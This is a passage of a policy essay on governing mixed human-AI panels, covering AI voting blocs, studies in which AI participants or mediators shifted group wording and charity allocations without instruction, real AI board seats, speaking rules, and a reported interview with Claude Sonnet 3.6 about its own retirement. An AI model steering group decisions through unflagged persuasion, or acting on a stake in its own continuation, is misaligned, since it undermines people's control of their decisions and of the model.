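Suppose the panel has four residents and three AI members that always vote alike, and a proposal needs four votes. The AI bloc is decisive when one, two or three residents also support the proposal, which can happen in 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 ways. Each resident is decisive in two cases, when she is the only resident to join the bloc and when all four residents support the proposal without it. That makes 14 + 4 × 2 = 22 decisive cases. The bloc accounts for 14 of them, so it has 64% of the power with 3/7 (43%) of the votes. Each resident has 2/22, or 1/11, of the power.

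The bloc wins unless all four residents vote against it, so a resident who disagrees with it needs the support of all three of her neighbours. The table shows the results for other numbers of copies when a proposal needs more than half of all votes.

| Copies voting alike | Share of votes | Share of power | Each resident's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 38% | 15% |
| 3 | 43% | 64% | 9% |
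| 4 | 50% | 79% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 100% | 0% |

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which isn't realistic. If the residents nearly always agree, a bloc of three will rarely change the outcome. But panels exist mostly for questions on which people disagree, and a bloc can decide those.

Three residents from one family could also form a bloc, and nobody would take away two of their votes. They differ from the AI members because each has her own claim to a vote and can break with the others, and because the family can't bring ten more members to the next meeting. The AI members don't need to conspire to vote alike, since they have the same training. If the three copies share one vote, everyone's power returns to 20%.

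### AI members in groups of 24

Similar AI systems can also affect a group that never votes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested this with a game in which players described a shape. Each group had 24 players. In each of 40 rounds, the game paired them at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Each player wrote one sentence about it, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned the human players more money, which gave them a reason to settle on a common description. The humans knew that some partners might be AI systems, but not how many.

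The researchers varied the share of AI players and measured how similar the descriptions were in the last round, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| AI share | Humans | AI players | Similarity in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe three patterns, depending on the number of AI players. With three, the group agreed more than humans did alone, and the AI players seemed to adapt to the humans. With eight or 12, neither side fully adapted to the other, and agreement fell. With 18, agreement was high again, but the humans had moved towards the AI players' way of describing the shape. The group with three AI players ended up using words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The humans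 in the group with 18 were also less happy with the description they had helped to settle on.

When AI players made up a third of the group, their contribution to the final words was 60.7%, adjusted for the number of humans and AI players. The researchers calculated this by taking the words that lasted through the final five rounds and looking at who used them soon after they first appeared. A score of 50% would mean that the average AI player contributed as much as the average human, so 60.7% means that it contributed roughly one and a half times as much. Without the adjustment, the AI players' share would be about 44%, which is still more than their share of the group.

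The AI players had less effect on ideas than on words. By a similar measure for groups of related descriptions, their contribution was about 36% when they were a third of the group and 100% when they were three quarters. So AI members may change the words a group uses while they are still a minority, and change what it talks about once they are a majority. On the budget panel, members might start saying "households at risk" instead of "the families by the river" well before any of them changes her mind about the wall.

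No AI player needed to be especially persuasive for this to happen. Chen and colleagues estimated each player's individual influence and found no significant difference between humans and AI players in any group. But the AI players' descriptions were much more alike than the humans' from the start and changed less from round to round, so the AI players acted as a bloc without planning to.

The researchers then changed the AI players' instructions, keeping their share at a third. Telling them to imitate their partners reduced their influence on ideas relative to their influence on words by 43%, but didn't significantly change how much the group agreed. Telling them to stick to their own descriptions more than doubled this relative influence and reduced agreement by about 10%. In DeGroot's model a stubborn member also gains influence, but the group still reaches agreement. A much smaller model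 was worse at keeping its descriptions consistent and had less influence, and agreement among the players rose to 0.73.

Unlike a decision about a town budget, the choice between "triangle" and "rabbit" had no consequences outside the game. The game also paid people to agree, which a good panel wouldn't do. The main AI player was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a fairly small open model, and Chen and colleagues expect the boundaries between the regimes to vary from model to model. The experiment seems to have used only one group for each share of AI players, so some of the differences could come from the particular people in a group. The results therefore don't show that one AI among four residents is safe or that three are too many. The more general finding, that similar members can shift a group without persuading anyone, seems more likely to hold elsewhere.

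### AI systems with real seats

On 26 September 2025, the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund of which it is the only shareholder. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), calls SKAI a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reports that it can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions.

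Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings it was eligible for in 2025, but does not report how SKAI voted. In August 2026, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page still listed SKAI as a member. A stock exchange notice from May, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), counts "eight people" on the board, which is correct only if SKAI is included. The board decides by simple majority, so SKAI could turn a 4–3 vote among the seven humans into a tie.

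Samruk-Kazyna's descriptions of SKAI are somewhat inconsistent. The fund called SKAI independent in its announcement, but its 2025 sustainability report lists four independent directors, all human. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, the fund describes SKAI as a platform that analyses past decisions and investments to support the board's work.

The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that SKAI has only one vote, that people will write its prompts, and that outsiders will never know how they framed them. If so, and if votes were counted by the person they represent, SKAI's vote would belong to whoever writes the prompts. The head of the fund's management already sits on the board that supervises management. If managers also wrote SKAI's prompts, they would in effect have two votes out of eight. SKAI also runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of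 the fund's portfolio companies. The fund's rules bar members with a conflict of interest from voting, but it isn't obvious how this applies to a director that depends on a portfolio company's computer.

The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that the United Arab Emirates' National Artificial Intelligence System would join the Cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* page also describes it as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards.

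In September 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved another system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisors that assess the effects of policies and make recommendations, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The article does not mention a vote. If the 32 advisors share a model, a minister who hears the economic, social and environmental advisors agree may be hearing one opinion three times. The Cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions, which could matter more than a vote, depending on how it works.

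Companies have given AI systems both voting and non-voting roles. Fergana News reports that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures let an algorithm called VITAL vote on investments in 2014, while Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company appointed its system, Aiden Insight, as a non-voting observer in 2024.

Blockchain organisations, whose members vote online on how to spend a shared fund, are a natural place for AI delegates because few members vote. In 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports one such blockchain, said it was developing AI delegates that would learn their users' preferences and vote on their behalf. It did not report that any were already in use.

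These organisations usually count digital tokens instead of people. A member with 100 tokens has 100 votes whether she uses one AI delegate or a thousand, so copying the delegate gains her nothing. The drawback is that rich members have more votes. Some organisations have tried to correct this by giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. An account with 100 tokens then gets 10 votes, but 100 accounts with one token each get 100. The rule is therefore fairer to small holders only as long as nobody can open extra accounts, which AI agents could do easily.

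### Voice without a vote

For an AI with no standing of its own, being allowed to speak but not vote has clear advantages. Residents can use what it knows, and extra copies add no influence as long as the chair treats a repeated argument as one argument. The people who voted remain answerable for the result, whereas a director on a board with a voting AI could say that the AI's vote had decided it. If the arrangement turns out to be too cautious, the town can add a vote later, which is probably easier than taking one away.

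The arrangement protects the residents less than it seems to, because a persuasive AI may be able to change the result without voting. Suppose three residents want the wall, while the fourth resident and the AI want the roads. If the AI votes but never speaks, the wall wins 3–2. Now suppose the AI speaks but has no vote. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI. If each of the three wall supporters has a 48% chance of changing sides, independently of the others, there is about a 47% chance that at least two will switch and the roads will win. At 34%, the rate achieved by the most successful group of human persuaders, that chance would be about 27%.

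Those chats were private, with no neighbour there to object, so the chance is probably lower on a panel. The AI's influence is also easier to defend than a vote, because residents still decide for themselves. But that influence is a greater danger than a vote would be, and a town that withholds the vote still has reason to worry about it.

An advantage of a vote is that everyone can see it. If SKAI's votes were public, Kazakhs could work out how often they changed a result, which nobody can do for an adviser's advice. Samruk-Kazyna aims for AI to support up to 70% of decisions across its portfolio companies within two years, and that support could easily affect more decisions than SKAI's one vote.

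If an AI does have standing, giving it a voice but no vote would be unjust. Washington, D.C. and the US overseas territories have members in the House of Representatives who can speak and sit on committees but can't vote on the final passage of laws. Many of their constituents resent this, because those laws bind them too. Emma could make the same complaint, but the town's lawyer can't, because she is there only to advise. A delegate differs from both because it may cast the vote of the resident who sent it without giving anyone an extra vote.

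Rules about AI seats also miss the most common way AI enters a meeting, which is through the human members who use it. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that company boards already use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. If three of the four residents ask the same chatbot how to vote and do as it suggests, they form a bloc with three of the panel's four votes, even though the panel has no AI member.

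## Designing rules for mixed groups

A town that lets its AI member speak but not vote still has to decide when the AI may speak, how much it may say and what the residents should know about it. Rules for this limit different kinds of influence, and most are fairly easy to get around. Researchers have tested a few of them on real groups.

### When the AI may speak

One rule makes the residents state their views before the AI says anything. This keeps the AI from framing the whole discussion and leaves a record of what each resident thought without help. But people who have stated their views aloud may keep defending them, even though they formed them before hearing the facts. Some online platforms do nearly the opposite. According to Enríquez and colleagues, the design choices of deliberation platforms such as Pol.is and Decidim include making participants engage with other people's views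 before adding their own. Private written statements are a reasonable compromise, since residents don't have to defend views that no one else has seen. But the chair would not know if a resident had already heard from an AI by asking a chatbot about the flood wall the night before.

Another rule lets the AI speak only on request. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 pairs of people, who held spoken discussions over video with an AI agent capable of subtle persuasion. Each pair tried three arrangements. In one, the agent sat at a virtual table and could speak at any time. In another, it stayed away from the table until someone invited it to contribute. In the third, it was absent from the shared call, and anyone who wanted its help had to enter a private room.

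When the agent was in the shared space, the pairs cooperated more and examined its contributions more critically. But they also engaged with it out of politeness, which gave it more chances to influence them. When the agent was in a private room, each person could filter what reached the other. But people also became more competitive, because they used the agent to strengthen their own side, and they did not notice it was persuading them, because its persuasion looked like support for what they already thought. For a budget panel, this favours requiring residents to put their requests to the AI aloud, so that the others hear both the question and the answer.

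A resident who likes what the AI says can easily get around a request rule by repeatedly inviting it to speak. The larger problem is that residents can't ask about a landfill they have never heard of. A quiet AI also can't help members whom the others ignore. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports on nine online discussion threads with 221 students over four days. In the threads without AI, 63% of participants received no reply, compared with 27% or 21% in the threads with AI agents, depending on the type of agent. The AI systems' own replies presumably account for much of that drop, but the students' own posts also covered a wider range of ideas. Their average similarity fell from 0.40 to about 0.30. The study had only nine threads, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

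If the AI is to raise points that nobody asks about, it needs a rule for when to speak. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes a design that models an agent's motivation to speak, whereas earlier systems mostly predicted the next speaker from the conversation so far. Whoever sets the motivation threshold controls how often the AI joins in. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a speech agent with a narrower trigger, which seems better suited to a panel. The agent reads a document the group shares and speaks only when the group misses or misstates a fact. It first gives people a chance to fix the mistake themselves, and it shows its source on a screen, so residents can check whether an interruption was justified. They would still need to agree on what counts as missing a fact, since a long budget contains thousands of facts that nobody mentions.

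The town could also make the AI wait before every reply, which gives residents time to answer each other first and to think of objections. In text chats, a delay combined with a length limit removed the AI's lead over coached debaters. A delay alone would probably limit the AI much less, because it could still reply with a page of text after the pause. The delay also leaves a wrong figure uncorrected for longer, and the correction may come after the panel has moved on to discussing the library.

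### How much it may say and what it must disclose

A cap on words or claims limits how much the residents have to absorb and check. Enríquez and colleagues report that some deliberation platforms already limit how often anyone may comment, to stop a few prolific users from dominating. The drawback is that residents don't hear whatever the AI leaves out. The easiest way around a cap is to have someone else present the material. For instance, a resident could read out three pages of AI-written argument in her own speaking time.

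A disclosure rule requires the AI to say it is an AI and name whoever owns, instructs or sent it. A label alone barely changes how far people move towards an AI's view, so the town should publish the instructions too. This may reduce an honest AI's influence. The rule should also cover what the AI claims about itself. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, AI agents with invented personas often shared personal experiences, which a language model hasn't had. An AI panel member that described its own flooded kitchen would mislead the residents even if its screen clearly labelled it as an AI.

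The town could also include several AI systems from different developers and have each argue for a different project. This limits the effect of any one model's tendencies and lets residents hear a well-informed objection to every claim. But they would take up more of the hour than a single system, and skilled advocacy for every project can make a weak option look as good as a strong one.

It is also hard to make the systems independent. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated online discussions with one AI model and measured how similar the comments were. The average similarity was 0.541 without personas and 0.458 with them, compared with 0.225 for human comments on the same topics. On Moltbook, a site where many different AI agents write all the posts, discussions were more varied than in the simulation with personas but less varied than human ones. So using a variety of models helps only partly.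 Residents may also give too much weight to agreement among the systems. Enríquez and colleagues list this among the obstacles to good deliberation as *correlation neglect*, the tendency to treat related sources as if they were independent.

Private ballots protect a resident who disagrees with the AI or with a neighbour who has sided with it. They also make it harder for the AI to work out which resident is wavering and aim its arguments at her. But they don't undo persuasion that has already succeeded, and they make it harder for the town to hold panel members responsible for their votes. The panel could keep its interim ballots private and hold the final vote in public, but that would bring back some of the social pressure at the end.

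Finally, the town can restrict the AI to an advisory role. Enríquez and colleagues favour a similar role, in which AI prompts reflection, summarises contributions and moderates discussions without drawing conclusions on anyone's behalf. The rule is simple to enforce when votes are counted, because the AI has no vote. But an AI can still change a decision without voting or even arguing for a position.

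### AI mediators and charity money

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind studies that show this. In groups of three, 879 people helped decide how to split $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each round, the members privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more weight in the final payout. Each group completed three rounds under three different conditions, in random order.

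The first study, with 204 people, compared three models given the same short instructions to help the group reach consensus. The second, with 675 people, compared having no AI with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version mainly summarised the discussion. The other looked for particular problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and responded mostly with questions.

| Second study, average per discussion | No AI | Summarising AI | Questioning AI |
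|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no AI | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither version significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, since the median score after the first discussion was already about 91 out of 100. The study was also somewhat smaller than planned. By the researchers' formula, they needed about 264 groups to detect a small effect reliably, but 225 finished, so they may have missed a small benefit from the AI.

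Yet the AI changed where the money went. In a budget of $1 million, the Global Fund for Women would lose up to $55,000. Parisi and colleagues looked for such shifts only in an exploratory analysis, and nine charities and two versions of the AI gave them 18 chances to find one. But the reported p-value is below 0.001, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for 18 comparisons.

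Nobody had told the AI to oppose that charity. Parisi and colleagues suspect from reading the transcripts that the AI often repeated a split one member had suggested, which made an unusual proposal look more official and gave the others a number to start from. If they are right, a mediator can favour one member's proposal just by restating it. Everyone had written down a private allocation before the discussion, so the rule that humans state their views first didn't prevent the shift.

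People liked having the AI there. Many said it had made the discussion more inclusive, although their turns were no more equal and they felt no more heard than without it. In the first study, they preferred the two wordier models to Claude 4.5 Haiku, even though people wrote slightly more in the groups with Haiku. Gemini wrote an average of 539 words in five minutes, while the three people together wrote 116. A word cap might therefore be unpopular with the people it protects, and the town shouldn't judge a set of rules mainly by whether residents say they enjoyed the meeting.

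These were five-minute chats among strangers who mostly agreed and had no stake in the result. The effects on a panel with a real conflict could be larger or smaller. There are also no results for a human facilitator, who might repeat unusual proposals too.

### Wikipedia's rule on AI-written comments

Wikipedia's volunteer editors settle disputes by arguing on discussion pages, so AI-written comments can affect what an article says. Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the site's norms but isn't a policy, tells editors not to use AI to generate comments. Its reason is that a comment is useful only if it represents an actual person's thoughts. Editors may still use AI to improve how they express their own ideas, for example to check grammar in a second language.

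Under the rule, other editors can first strike out an obviously AI-written comment or collapse it, which hides it behind a link. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup guide, a page of advice from volunteers, recommends asking the person to restate the argument in their own words. If they keep posting AI-written comments, other editors can report them, and a persistent offender may lose the right to edit.

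Enforcement depends on recognising AI text, which is difficult. The guide reports that heavy users of language models correctly identify AI-written articles about 90% of the time, while people who rarely use them do little better than chance. The best detection software is more than 95% accurate but can still produce many false accusations. If 50 of 1,000 comments come from an AI and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it will flag about 48 AI-written comments and about 48 human ones. The guide therefore tells editors not to rely only on software. Some websites also offer to "humanize" AI text so that detectors miss it.

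The discussion forum LessWrong tries to make AI-written text harmless instead of removing it. Users may post such text without worrying about its quality if they label it and put it in a collapsible section, and if the rest of the post makes sense without it. This takes readers very little time and preserves anything useful the AI found, but it depends on people labelling the text honestly.

Wikipedia's rule suits a place where contributors speak for themselves and can add their own sources. If the budget panel applied it strictly, it would exclude a correct warning about a landfill because of who wrote it. But the request to restate an argument in one's own words would work well there, because a resident who has to explain the AI's point without reading it out will usually discover whether she understands it.

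### A 60-minute meeting

The budget panel can combine several of these rules and change them during the meeting. *ChatMuse* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for small groups, supports this approach. It found that a fixed level of AI initiative may not suit every user, and suggests adapting the level to the stage of the conversation.

A week before the meeting, the town publishes the AI's instructions, the name of its developer and a list of its main points, with sources. The residents can submit written points too. The AI may not talk to any of them privately about the budget. On the day, the panel follows this timetable:

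| Minutes | Panel | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | The chair explains the rules and who supplies and instructs the AI | Silent |
| 3–5 | First private ballot | Silent |
| 5–17 | Each resident speaks for three minutes, in an order drawn by lot | Silent |
| 17–18 | Second private ballot | Silent |
| 18–22 | Residents listen | Makes up to five claims, each with a source |
| 22–23 | Third private ballot | Silent |
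| 23–37 | Residents question the AI and check its claims | Answers in up to 60 words, for at most five minutes in total |
| 37–38 | Fourth private ballot | Silent |
| 38–54 | Residents discuss the budget among themselves | Off |
| 54–57 | Residents put forward proposals and the chair reads them out | Off |
| 57–60 | Residents vote in public | Off |

On each private ballot, a resident divides the $1 million among the three projects. She uses a code number so that a clerk can match her ballots without knowing whose they are. The clerk does not show the ballots to the AI, the chair or the other residents until the meeting is over.

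During the questions, the AI may interrupt on Jarvis's condition, that someone has misstated a figure from the published accounts and nobody has corrected it within 20 seconds. In its last answer, it must say whether it has changed its recommendation and, if so, which resident's point changed it. This gives the residents some evidence that it has listened to them.

The AI speaks for at most nine minutes, or 15% of the hour. If the residents need more, they can ask for the written list. Turning the AI off for the last 22 minutes gives them time to compare doubts and notice where they have only been repeating the AI. But a wrong figure might then go unnoticed, so it would be sensible to allow one written question to the AI if three residents ask for it.

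The final vote needs three of the four residents. If no proposal gets that many, the decision goes back to the town council.

The timetable can't prevent a resident from consulting a chatbot at home, and its private ballots take five minutes, which is a lot for a one-hour meeting. A resident who has written down a position four times may also find it harder to give up.

### Measuring the AI's influence

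The ballots before and after each AI contribution show how far the residents moved at that point. Suppose the average share for road repairs rises from 35% to 47% while the AI presents its claims. Some of that change might have happened anyway, because people go on thinking about what their neighbours said. To estimate how much, researchers need panels without an AI that fill in the same ballots at the same times. If support for the roads rises by five points in those panels, the estimate of the AI's effect is

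(47 − 35) − (40 − 35) = 7 points,

or $70,000.

What the comparison measures depends on what the other panels do during the four minutes. If the residents keep talking, it measures the effect of everything the AI contributes. If a clerk reads out the AI's five claims instead, both kinds of panel get the same information, so any remaining difference comes from how the AI presents it or from the fact that it is an AI.

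The average can also stay the same when residents change their allocations, for example if one shifts 20 points from the wall to the roads and another shifts 20 points the other way. So the clerk should also add up how much each person moved. For one resident, that is ½ Σ |after − before| over the three projects, which gives 20 for each of these two people.

One panel can't provide a reliable estimate. If the same panels meet both with and without the AI, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

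G = 7.85 / d²,

where d is the average difference between a panel's two results divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) takes 32 panels, and a small one (d = 0.2) takes 197. Parisi and colleagues used the same formula with a stricter threshold. A single town would have to share results with others or recruit volunteers for practice panels.

A shift in the ballots doesn't by itself show that anything unfair happened. If the AI tells the panel that the wall would stand on an old landfill, support for the wall should fall, and it would be more worrying if it didn't. The size of a shift doesn't show its cause either, since a true and important fact may change support by 20 points and a false claim by only two.

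The town would learn more by checking whether the claims that persuaded people were true, and whether residents had time to challenge them. It could also ask each resident who changed her ballot to write down why. In practice panels, researchers could assign the AI a different project to argue for each time. If it moves people equally far towards whichever project it is assigned, its success shows that it can persuade, but is little evidence about the projects. If it can win support for the roads but not for the library, the arguments for them probably differ in strength.

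By these tests, the shift in the charity studies is hard to defend, although it was small. The AI was there to help the groups talk, but it seems to have moved money without giving anyone a reason. A group can also treat the river resident unfairly even when no votes change, for example if the others had all decided before she spoke and nobody listened to her.

### Who writes the rules

Wikipedia lets its editors write the rules on AI that they must follow. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that a new guideline on AI-written articles won overwhelming support in a debate with more than 40 participants. The earlier guideline had banned only new articles that an AI wrote from scratch, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder. They replaced it once they had some experience of the problem. The weakness of this method is that the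 few editors who take part decide for everyone else.

On a town panel, the residents have the strongest right to approve the rules, since the rules protect their influence. But they shouldn't write them during the meeting, because a road supporter who knows that the AI has found a drainage problem would have a motive to cut its claims from five to two. The council could propose the rules before anyone knows what is on the agenda, and the panel could approve them at its first session. Giving the rules an expiry date, perhaps after ten meetings, would force a review of the results.

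The developer shouldn't set the rules, but in practice it often has a large influence on them. Weinberg argues that public bodies lack the technical staff to write precise contracts for deliberation tools, and that they routinely waive their audit rights or use those rights poorly. Such tools have no established international standard like the one for monitoring election technology. A developer can also change how its system behaves without asking the town, so tests from last year's meetings may no longer apply.

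Weinberg recommends independent testing before a public body uses AI to summarise people's views. A tool that didn't preserve rare and dissenting views about as well as humans do would be disqualified. Participants should also be able to see how the system classified what they said and report mistakes. For the budget panel, an independent tester could run the practice panels and publish the results, including any consistent shift towards one project. A small town probably can't afford this alone, which is a good argument for shared standards.

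The AI could comment on the rules in writing, since it may notice that a five-claim limit would leave out something important. The residents should set the rules without the AI present, because a persuasive system shouldn't help decide how much persuasion the panel allows.

### If the AI had interests

All of these rules aim to be fair to the residents. If the AI had interests too, the town would owe it some fairness, even if it had no claim to a vote. A modest version of that fairness would give the AI a way to object, an explanation whenever the panel excludes or silences it, and a regular review of its position.

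An AI's objections need to go to someone who can act on them and who doesn't work for the developer. Otherwise the AI could complain only to the party with the most control over it. The objections would be hard to interpret, because training affects what a model says about its own treatment. A system may ask for more speaking time because its developer rewarded it for being helpful, or never complain because it learned not to. The town would also have to treat the same complaint from fifty copies as one piece of evidence, even though the copies might be more than one being.

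Anthropic has begun, in a limited way, to ask models for their views. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), the company said it would interview its models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who had grown attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published guidance for those users.

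These requests were easy to grant, so they don't show what Anthropic would do if a model objected to something profitable. The company also designs the model, asks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Still, an interview takes little effort and creates a record, which would matter if people later concluded that such systems had interests.

Giving reasons for excluding an AI would be useful even if the AI has no interests. Residents and the developer can check a reason such as "The AI repeated a claim after a resident had disproved it." A chair who has to write down a weak reason, such as "The chair found it annoying," may reconsider. The written reason would also help show whether the chair was trying to keep out an unwelcome argument.

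Reviewers should reassess the rules on a fixed schedule and whenever the developer replaces the model, because a conclusion about one system may not apply to the next. They could restore speaking time that the town took away as a precaution, or find stronger evidence that the system has interests. For a system like Emma, the brain emulation with a humanlike mind, a complaints procedure would not be enough. She could use it to object that she has no vote, and the reviewers would have to decide whether to give her one.
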